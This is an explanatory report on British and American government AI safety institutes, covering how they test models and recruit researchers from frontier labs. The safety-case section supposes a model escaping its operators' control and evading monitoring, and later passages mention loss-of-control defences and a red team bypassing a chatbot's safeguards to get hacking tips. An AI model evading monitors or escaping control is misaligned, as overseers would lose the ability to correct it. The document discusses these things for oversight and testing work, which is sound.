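# Recruiting AI company researchers into government AI safety institutes

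## What government AI safety institutes do and why they recruit from AI companies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and studies the risks they pose. Britain launched one in November 2023, and the United States announced another at the same time. The European Union gave comparable work to its AI Office, which also has legal powers over the companies that develop models. These bodies need staff who know how such models behave, and many of those people work for the companies that build the models. Governments have therefore recruited from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as from universities. Defenders of the practice say that hardly anyone else can run the tests well, while critics doubt that people can fairly judge companies they have just left.

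### Frontier models and how testers evaluate them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for the US government's own testing scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Outsiders therefore cannot say exactly which models the scheme covers.

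An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might want to know how reliably a model can book a flight as an agent, carrying out a chain of steps without a person guiding each one. They first define the task, such as buying the cheapest direct flight from London to Rome on a given day, with no paid extras. They then build a copy of an airline's website so that no money changes hands, give the model a browser, and run the task a hundred times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. If the model books the right ticket in 80 runs, its success rate is 80%.

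Older methods would have checked only the final booking. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations and used the flight example in an interview for the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, said that this can miss a serious mistake made on the way. So the testers read the full record of each run, and find that in 15 of the 80 correct bookings the agent typed the passenger's passport number into an advertiser's form. Their report gives 80 correct bookings and 65 clean ones, along with the version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the ways in which the mock website differs from a real one. A test of whether a model can help someone attack a computer network works the same way, though the testers may keep the details private.

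Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix any problems. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 in this way.

### The British and American bodies since 2023

The British institute began in mid-2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models before and after release, study safeguards and ways of controlling AI systems, award research grants and brief ministers. The institute describes its design as "like a startup in the government", and in mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff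 and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". In September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.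 CAISI then became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, by mid-October.

The centre's role has changed as well as its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from that spring, lists the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas. The same small staff thus examines American companies' products and helps to promote them. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,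 according to the Associated Press.

Neither body has a general power to demand an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed later ones (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for testing these models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,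 keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

The companies' consent may not be entirely free. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* cites the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic as a sign that the US government will apply pressure when it wants something.

Britain's access is weaker still, because the main developers are American. In September 2026 the UK institute wrote that Anthropic had allowed no organisation outside the United States to use its Mythos 5.1 model, and press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed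 about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### The case for hiring from frontier labs

Much of the knowledge that goes into building a frontier model is never published. Companies keep some of it secret for commercial reasons. Much of the rest is practical skill, such as knowing which instructions and tools help a model perform at its best, and when a surprising score means the test is faulty. People learn this by working on large models, and few organizations outside the frontier labs have the computing power for that work.

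A tester who lacks this skill will tend to underestimate the model. If the flight testers had supplied a browser tool that could not scroll down a page, the agent might have failed all hundred runs, and they would have reported that the model could not book flights. Any user with a better tool would soon have found that it could. That mistake would do little damage, but the same mistake about a model's ability to break into networks would falsely reassure a government. The UK institute evidently saw this problem. According to the AI Security Institute's record of its work, in November 2024 it offered a bounty for new evaluations and for "agent scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it take actions. The bounty also suggests that the institute thought people outside its staff had some of this skill.

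Experienced staff also help governments assess what AI companies publish about themselves. A developer may report that its model failed a dangerous task without saying clearly how many attempts it allowed or whether the safeguards were switched on. Someone who has run such tests inside a company knows to ask about these details. In September 2026 Trump called on the leading companies to practise "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reported two months later that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Under such an arrangement, much of the public's protection depends on officials who can recognise a weak claim.

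Ministers also need advice at short notice. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written at the end of November 2026 by the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), describes the growing risks of AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors were highly uncertain, but concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The same day, Burnham called for an international agreement and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Without its own experts, the government would have had to ask the companies for this advice. Burnham did speak to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, but he could compare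 their views with those of his own advisers.

These arguments support hiring different kinds of people. The points about craft and about underestimating models favour people who have worked at a frontier lab. Fast advice to a prime minister requires an expert inside government who can explain evidence clearly, and that person might come from a university or an intelligence agency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* makes the broader claim that responsible action on AI "requires technical expertise" at "the heart of government". It is a recruitment notice, so it can be expected to put the need strongly.

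### The case against

People who have spent years at frontier labs may bring the labs' assumptions with them. They may take for granted that increasingly capable models will and should be built, or that the risks worth measuring are the ones the companies already measure. Even a former employee who treats every developer fairly might never think to test for a harm that her old colleagues did not discuss.

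The American record complicates this objection, however, because politicians can narrow an institute's view without former lab staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He cited the appointment of the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force as a sign that the administration is pushing this framing.

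Researchers can also have a financial conflict of interest, such as shares in a former employer that could fall in value after a bad test result. Governments can require divestiture (selling the shares) or recusal (standing aside from decisions that affect the company), but recusal keeps researchers away from the models they know best. Neither remedy removes the incentive for an official who hopes to return to a frontier lab to stay on good terms with it. Critics call this movement of staff between a public body and the industry it oversees the revolving door.

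Companies also have a stake in how governments design the tests. OpenAI has called for a law requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, and The Decoder observed that such a rule would favour large, well-funded developers over cheaper rivals. The proposal may still be right, but a government weighing it would want advice from at least some people who have never worked for a company that stands to gain from it.

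The pool of candidates is small, so an institute that recruits from it comes to depend on a few people. Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, was the UK institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She left both full-time jobs for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair. The government had not yet named a new adviser when it announced the change in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has also left his post, and de Zoete and Burnikell have replaced its interim director. The institute lost a large share of its leadership within months, which matters because its standing with the labs rests partly on personal relationships.

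If citizens suspect that evaluators are judging their former colleagues' work, a favourable report will not reassure them even when it is correct. The best answer is to publish methods and results so that others can check them. However, the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been told to answer informally to a White House office. NIST has issued guidance under the centre's new name on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but guidance for developers is no substitute for test results.

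### Other ways to staff an institute

A government could train the civil servants it already has. The strongest reason to do so is that they tend to stay and have no former employer among the companies under test. Long residence in the country also helps with security clearance. The UK institute warns applicants that the highest level of vetting usually requires ten or more years of residence, which excludes many foreign researchers. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, so the British state already had some expertise of its own. However, a training course cannot reproduce years of work on large models, the models change during the course, and officials who become experts can earn far more at a frontier lab.

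Academics are used to publishing and to criticizing one another's methods, and a professor on leave has a job to return to outside the industry. The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge within its first eleven weeks. But academics have less contact with frontier development, because a university group can rarely afford to train a model of the relevant size and rarely gets to see how a company trains one. Some professors also aren't fully independent of the industry, because they hold company grants or part-time company posts.

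Contracting outside evaluators is attractive because a specialist firm can pay market salaries and grow quickly, and a government can hire two firms and compare their results. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted the work of such firms. However, AI companies can limit the evaluators' access and stop using their services, as the Associated Press noted. If a government paid the evaluators, they would no longer fear losing a client, but they would still need the developer's agreement to access the model. Contracting reduces the number of experts a government needs on its staff, but the government would still need some to write the contract and recognize poor work.

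### Career officials, fixed-term specialists and political appointees

The terms on which someone joins government affect how much these objections matter. A career official holds a lasting post, normally wins it in open competition, and serves whichever party is in power. Dismissing her requires a formal process, so she can report unwelcome findings at less personal risk. If she came from a frontier lab, her ties to it are likely to weaken over time.

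Some specialists join an institute on fixed terms because they have a particular skill. This suits researchers who would not leave their field for a lifetime in the civil service, and it lets the institute refresh its knowledge as the technology changes. But these specialists soon start thinking about their next employer, and the most likely ones include the companies whose models they have been testing. The UK institute also takes some people on secondment, where the home organisation usually remains the employer. Someone lent by a company would have a sharper conflict of interest than a former employee, because they would be returning to that company.

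A minister or president chooses a political appointee and can usually dismiss them at will. The appointee may have influence with the leader, and some observers make the same argument for moving the US centre closer to the White House, where it might gain prominence and money. But an appointee who reports that a favoured company's model is dangerous can be dismissed the same week, whatever their technical standing.

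## How the UK institute hires AI researchers under civil service rules

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD two months earlier to join the department. To hire more researchers, the Taskforce and the institute that succeeded it had to find a way around the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay. Those rules suit people who can wait for a job and have no competing offers from frontier labs.

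### From one researcher to more than a hundred

After eleven weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, according to its *First progress report* (2023). They had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, and research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the Bletchley Park summit. The Taskforce put Ollie Ilott, an experienced official from Downing Street, in charge of the organisation.

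At the end of October 2023, *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) put the team's total experience at 150 years and said that its research capacity had tripled. Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI that month. In February 2024, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced 168 years of experience, 23 technical researchers and two new research directors: Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. It also announced two departures. Krueger was returning to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had presented as a research director in October, would collaborate with the institute in some other way.

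Hogarth called years of experience the institute's core performance measure, but the 168-year total is hard to interpret. It does not separate years at a frontier lab from years at a university, and ten researchers with one year each would add as much to it as one researcher with ten years. If the total covers only the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each.

In February 2024 Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. By May he had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and was planning an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. The technical staff has since more than tripled, to over 100. The institute can award more than £15 million in research grants and has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, according to its *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding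 of the risks*. The government's extra £120 million could pay for further growth.

The institute also turned to outside organisations for skills it could not hire quickly. In its first months the Taskforce brought in ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security firm Trail of Bits. It arranged for the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, another nonprofit, to join on secondment. By February 2024 Hogarth counted more than 20 partner organisations, almost as many as the institute had technical researchers.

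### What open competition involves

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, explains what these terms mean in practice in its *Recruitment Principles 2018*. Merit means appointing the best available person, judged against published criteria. Fairness means assessing all candidates objectively and in the same way. A competition is open when the department advertises the job publicly and anyone may apply.

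To hire an engineer to build tests of models' hacking skills, the institute sets up a panel of at least two people. The panel's chair approves the criteria, timetable and pay before the job is advertised. The institute leaves the advert up long enough to attract a strong field. The panel assesses every applicant against the same criteria, ranks those who could do the job, and must recommend the top-ranked candidate. If that candidate has a better offer from Anthropic, the institute has little room to outbid it, because paying more than 20% above the advertised salary requires the Commission's approval. If the candidate declines, the institute can offer the job to the next person on the list or close the competition.

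These steps guard against favouritism, but they are slow. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) accepts that leading AI researchers normally expect to start work one week after applying. It offers no evidence for that figure, which seems fast even for a start-up. Even if the norm is longer, a process that takes months will lose candidates who have several offers.

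### Hiring under a class approval

Section 12 of the same Act lets the Commission waive open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission has ten categories of exception. One covers temporary appointments of up to two years, when the need is too urgent or the job too short for a full competition. Others cover secondments and people with highly specialist skills.

Departments can make many of these appointments on their own authority. They need the Commission's approval before appointing anyone at Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2, the grade of a director, or anyone whose salary reaches the minimum of that band. *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, by the Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, gave that minimum as £97,000. A research engineer at the institute may earn more than that without managing anyone. The department would then have to explain in a business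 case why no existing official could do the job and why an open competition would not work. The Commission could approve the request, shorten the appointment or refuse.

With a class approval, the department doesn't have to make that case for each person. The Commission approves a type of post in advance and sets conditions, and the department can then fill such posts without asking again. This also saves work for the Commission, which considered 442 exceptions between January and November 2025 (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*).

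The Commission piloted class approvals with the UK institute. In 2024 the department argued that it needed the team urgently and could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The Commission let the institute hire a small number of people if they fitted agreed types of role and had technical and behavioural interviews. The institute regularly reported how it used the permission, and the Commission allowed more appointments as it gained confidence in the process. The Commission has since given class approvals to other organisations.

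Departments must report each appointee to the Civil Service Commission, which publishes details of the senior or highly paid ones every six months. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) covers April to September 2025 and lists 15 people at the institute, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They include research engineers, software engineers, a chief information security officer and a head of alignment, who leads research on making AI systems behave as intended. The other 18 people on the list were secondees, mostly lawyers and academics, so the institute was the only body listed that hired staff directly. The Commission leaves out anyone whose name it has redacted for confidentiality, so the institute may have hired more.

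The department's case relied heavily on scarce skills, yet the Commission recorded these people as temporary appointees rather than highly specialist ones. Both categories allow two years, so the choice doesn't affect the length of their contracts. But it is hard to call a head of alignment or a security chief short-term when the institute will need both for as long as it tests models. The department also claimed urgency, which is a better justification for the temporary category.

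Whichever route it uses, the department, not the Commission, carries out background checks and handles any question of propriety, including a recruit's ties to a former employer. The Taskforce promised in 2023 that all its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. People who join by exception are full civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to be honest, objective and impartial.

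### Pay and the gap with frontier labs

The institute pays its technical staff a base salary, which rises with seniority, plus a technical talent allowance. The allowance is paid with the salary, and staff can spend it as they like. The table gives the pay scales from the AI Security Institute's 2025 job advert, *Research Engineer- Control Team*. The last column is the employer's pension contribution, calculated as 28.97% of the base salary.

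| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £10,300 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £12,300 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £16,200 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £19,900 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 | about £19,900 |

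At level 7 the allowance is larger than the base salary. The AI Security Institute tells applicants on its careers page that it calculates the pension contribution on the base alone, so the contribution is worth about £19,900 a year. A candidate who assumed it was calculated on the full £145,000 of base and allowance would expect £42,000.

The institute has been inconsistent about whether its pension contribution applies to the full salary or only to the base. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, an advert online in April 2026, offered a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full amount. A contribution on the base salary alone would be half that. The careers page, which counts only the base, is probably right, because its rule also fits the adverts from 2023. According to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, one of those offered a base of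 £54,710, total pay of at least £105,000 and pension contributions of over £14,000. At a rate close to today's, a contribution on the full salary would have been about twice as large.

The 2026 advert used the same scales as the 2025 one for levels 4 to 6. Its range of £85,000 to £135,000 also matches the 2023 adverts, so inflation has reduced the real value of these salaries. The scales also explain why research engineers appear on the Commission's list beside directors. Every base salary is below £97,000, so the Commission must be counting the allowance.

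These salaries are high for government. The Stack put the average for a civil servant in London at about £39,000 in 2023. But they are low for the people the institute most wants to hire, as Hogarth admitted in his second progress report. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted.

The exact gap between the institute's pay and the labs' is harder to establish, because the OpenAI and DeepMind job adverts that The Stack looked at in 2023 promised only "competitive" pay. The Stack also cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million, several times the institute's top rate. That figure is too old to show what labs pay in 2026, but Hogarth's remark that researchers' pay had "ballooned" by 2023 suggests that the gap had not closed by then. Labs can also offer shares, which a government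 department cannot.

The institute could probably afford higher pay. A hundred researchers at level 7 would cost about £16.5 million a year in salaries and pensions, a quarter of its £66 million budget, and many of its staff earn less than level 7 pay. The rest of the budget has to cover other staff and the research, but raising those hundred salaries by half would add only about £7 million. The pay ceiling therefore seems to reflect how much more the government is willing to pay researchers than other officials.

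To make up the difference, the institute offers researchers what a lab cannot easily match. They can study unreleased models from several competing developers, whereas a lab's employees mostly see their own company's. This early access depends on the developers' consent, as the institute found with Mythos 5.1. Researchers also have no product to ship, and they can publish. Some value working with officials. Irving called it "extremely motivating" to do technical work alongside policy and civil service experts.

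### Interviews, nationality and vetting

Applicants for technical jobs send the institute a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills tests, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding exercise, and have two to four further interviews, including one with the leadership. These three to six stages would be hard to fit into a week. A class approval saves the institute the time of running a full competition or waiting for the Commission, but it does not shorten the tests or the security checks.

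According to its careers page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in Britain. In its 2026 research scientist advert, however, the institute applied the ordinary nationality rules to a technical post and said that it could not sponsor visas. An American engineer at a San Francisco lab would be eligible under the careers page policy but not under the advert, unless she also held another qualifying nationality or status. The difference matters because most of the leading labs are American.

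Everyone who joins must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline security check. For the control team, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, the institute also strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level up, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, so even a British citizen who has spent the past few years at a Californian lab might not qualify. The institute could still hire her, since some jobs need no further vetting, but it might have to keep her away from sensitive work at first. Ellie O'Shea, a recruitment consultant, told The Stack that clearance makes people more valuable to companies and helps them earn more on future projects.

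In late November 2026 the institute listed no technical research posts on its careers page, although it was still looking for an engineer to run its workplace technology. It gave no reason there. Several of its leaders had left that autumn, so it may have been waiting for their successors to set priorities, or it may have been between recruitment rounds. It may also still have been hiring researchers, because an appointment by exception does not require a public advert.

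### Whether exceptions weaken appointment on merit

An interview can show that someone is able to do a job, and an open competition also shows that no other applicant would have done it better. Without a competition, the institute may hire people its staff already know, which would make everyone more likely to share the assumptions of a few labs. Other people may never hear about the job, and they would struggle to challenge the appointment because the Commission accepts complaints about recruitment only where a department has held a competition.

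Owen replies that the Commission helped the institute "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. She has a good case on ability, since several technical interviews probably reveal more about an engineer than a conventional civil service panel would. Defenders of competition also tend to overlook that a panel can appoint only someone who is still available. If the best engineer takes a job at a lab in the second week, the person who wins the competition two months later is not the best the institute could have hired.

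Owen's reply is less convincing on openness. The Commission describes the interviews it required but does not mention advertising, and the institute had evidently been able to advertise some of these jobs. In January 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, invited applications on the public Civil Service Jobs website for research engineers, software engineers and a chief information security officer. The Commission's 2025 list includes people with all three titles whom the institute appointed by exception. Perhaps the earlier competitions attracted too few good candidates. The list gives only names, job titles and terms. The Commission could settle the point by also publishing how many people applied and how the institute found the ones it chose.

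Evidence from the rest of government is mixed and bears only indirectly on class approvals. In 2024 the Civil Service Commission examined 550 exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August. Its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) reports that the Commission was largely satisfied and found only two minor breaches, both over record-keeping. But some departments had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. When the Commission checked again a year later, only about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations, according to its *Exceptions*.

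In a broader audit, the Civil Service Commission (2025) recorded 234 breaches of its recruitment rules in 2024–25, 99 of them serious, though it attributed the increase from 71 the year before to closer inspection. Departments had often failed to get approval for highly paid exceptions, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*. A class approval makes that breach less likely because the department already has permission, but it also means the Commission doesn't examine each case before the person starts work.

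The time limit is therefore an important safeguard. Departments can make some junior administrative staff permanent after a temporary appointment, but the Commission's rules don't allow this for researchers. After two years, the institute must ask the Commission to extend the researchers' appointments, hold an open competition that they would have to win, or let them go. The earliest appointments on the 2025 list end around April 2027. By then the institute will have had two years to advertise those jobs, so urgency will be a much weaker reason for not doing so.

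## Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind to the UK institute

Geoffrey Irving has described in unusual detail what changes for a researcher who leaves a frontier lab for the UK institute. He wrote one essay six months after joining the institute and another shortly before leaving it, and he has discussed the job in several interviews. He led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so he can compare the institute with two labs. But he was a senior figure who enjoyed the work, and he invites readers to apply in both essays, so his account should be checked against other people's.

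### Why he left DeepMind

Early in his career, Irving worked on computational physics and geometry for Pixar and Weta Digital, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. He later co-led a Google Brain project that used neural networks to prove theorems, then ran the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. At those two labs he helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined the institute in April 2024 as a research director, later becoming its chief scientist.

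Irving's main worry was time. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that researchers had known about many of the problems in AI safety for years without making much progress on them, while AI advanced quickly. Every existing safety technique still had to pass important theoretical or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it. He expected good solutions eventually, and he wanted governments to help companies coordinate so that researchers had time to find them. He doubted that the labs could do this alone. Even those that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do", he told Billy Perrigo of TIME in 2024.

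Irving also thought he would be more useful in government, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He wanted more safety researchers to follow him, though not all of them.

Finally, Irving was uneasy that safety research inside a company can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. In his own field, for example, training on human ratings made chatbots less likely to produce offensive answers, but also far more helpful and so easier to sell. He believed that the benefits of such work often outweighed the risks, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". At the institute, he felt relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall.

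### Safety cases and the move to broader advice

While he was deciding whether to join, Irving asked what he would work on, since other staff already ran the evaluations. Someone replied "What do you think?", so he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. His first subject was safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

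Suppose a company wants to let a model manage its computer network unattended. The company has to argue that the model won't escape its operators' control and do serious harm. If the model is weak, the company can argue that it lacks the necessary skills and point to the hacking tests it failed. A reviewer would then ask whether the testers had given the model good tools and enough attempts. If a newer model passes those tests, the company can no longer make that argument. It might argue instead that its monitoring software would catch any dangerous action in time, and the reviewer would want to see skilled people try to get past the monitoring. If the model could evade the monitoring, the company would have to show that the model had no harmful goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

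Irving's research set out arguments like these for models ranging from those too weak to cause severe harm to those strong enough for misaligned goals to matter. Setting out an argument this way shows which steps lack good evidence, and for the strongest models, many steps did. He acknowledged in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that evaluations could not "confidently rule out all risks". The institute therefore does not certify any model as safe.

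The institute set up a Safety Case Team soon after Irving arrived and later split it into several teams because, as he explains in his leaving essay, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), different risks called for different work. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards against it, so the institute's researchers can try to break those safeguards. There was much less agreement about whether people might lose control of an AI system, and no developer had defences in place when the institute began studying this, so one of its teams had to simulate a defence while another attacked it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors as defences of this kind.

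Irving's work broadened too. At first, about 80% of his technical advising was on a narrow subject, safety cases, and 20% was on everything else, from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the time he left, about 20% was on a narrow subject, now alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Promotion probably explains part of this shift, because a chief scientist at a lab would also have less time for his own subject. Working in government made more difference to whom he advised. Some of his favourite meetings brought together machine learning researchers, civil servants, lawyers and policy experts to work out how the government should deal with AI.

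Within days of Irving's arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He then travelled to Seoul with the British delegation. A newly arrived researcher at a lab would rarely get the chance to do this work. The wording of such commitments matters because someone later has to turn it into tests. An international text agreed that year singled out the potential ability of models "to evade human oversight", according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, and the institute then had to help work out specific thresholds. Irving doesn't say which words he changed in the Seoul commitments, so it is hard to judge how much his advice improved them.

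### Access to models

When he left DeepMind, Irving thought he was largely giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. Most of the research he cared about seemed to need access to a lab's models and computing power. A lab researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden dangerous behaviour can examine its internal workings, or retrain a copy and see what changes, which a tester who can only send the model questions cannot do.

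The institute has mostly had to work in that second way. In 2023 the government asked the labs for their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and a lab's most valuable property. The labs refused. According to TIME, officials soon realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface and privately conceded that the request had been a mistake. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them, so the labs agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because the same skill in designing experiments would apply to both.

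Irving acknowledged to TIME that, with the access the institute then had, some experiments could "only be conducted at the labs". He said the institute would ask for model weights again if it needed them, but in January 2025 it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to study them.

It is unclear how far this has improved. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's researchers received no information about how the leading models are trained. But in November, the AI Security Institute's *About* page claimed "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if only some companies share their methods, or if companies began sharing them over the summer. The institute gives no details, and its own promotional page is weaker evidence than independent reporting.

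The institute's access to company models can also shrink. In April 2026 Anthropic let it test Mythos, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. No other government body outside the United States had access, and the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In his leaving essay the following month, Irving cited the wide interest in those findings as evidence of the institute's influence. He wrote at a high point for the institute, before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it, which may partly explain his optimism.

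### Independent research

Irving came to think he had exaggerated what he was giving up by leaving DeepMind. He had believed that most of the important safety research belonged in a lab, but in *Reflections on AISI* he wrote, "This was a bad take!" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". Work that needs large-scale training or full access to a model's internals is easier inside a company, but people who do it can come to see it as the only work that matters. He also thought that culture and some groupthink kept the labs' safety research narrow, and that outside groups might find the strategies that succeed.

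The institute's research on controlling AI systems gives this view some support, because it began before any developer had deployed such defences. But that doesn't show that the developers acted because of the institute, and Irving doesn't claim that they did. He also had a reason to favour independent research by then, because he announced in the same essay that he was leaving to found a non-profit alignment organisation, which hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million.

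The non-profit, Resolution, acknowledges what it loses by staying outside the labs, including access to models and a view of how companies train them. Its founders accepted this because they feared that joining a lab would draw them into the same urgent, mostly experimental work as everyone else. They also thought that "we might need to yell" if their research showed that alignment was harder than companies assumed, and that this would be easier from outside.

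Moving to the institute frees researchers from a company's commercial interests but puts new limits on what they can say in public. As chief scientist, Irving could speak frankly about the technical outlook. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, thought he had painted "a genuinely alarming picture". Irving had left the institute by 29 June 2026, when Tom Reed recorded a podcast interview with him. Reed asked when the world should slow AI development, and Irving answered "Now." A serving official would normally leave a call like that to ministers.

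### Influence on governments and companies

In that podcast, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that working in government had given him advantages he did not have at OpenAI or DeepMind. He was close to policy and to the national security agencies, which hold some of the information needed to understand AI risks, and other governments would listen to him. "Sometimes governments only listen to governments," he said. The institute would combine its own findings with those of outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research and present them to foreign officials, who paid more attention than they would have to the evaluators alone.

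The institute also deals with several developers at once. A safety researcher at a company might persuade colleagues to change how they train the next model, which nobody at the institute has the power to do. But that change helps only one company's models, whereas the institute can look for the same weakness in every model it tests. Its red team (researchers who attack models to find weaknesses) got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team tells companies what it finds, and they "try to fix it, report something back to us", its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times.

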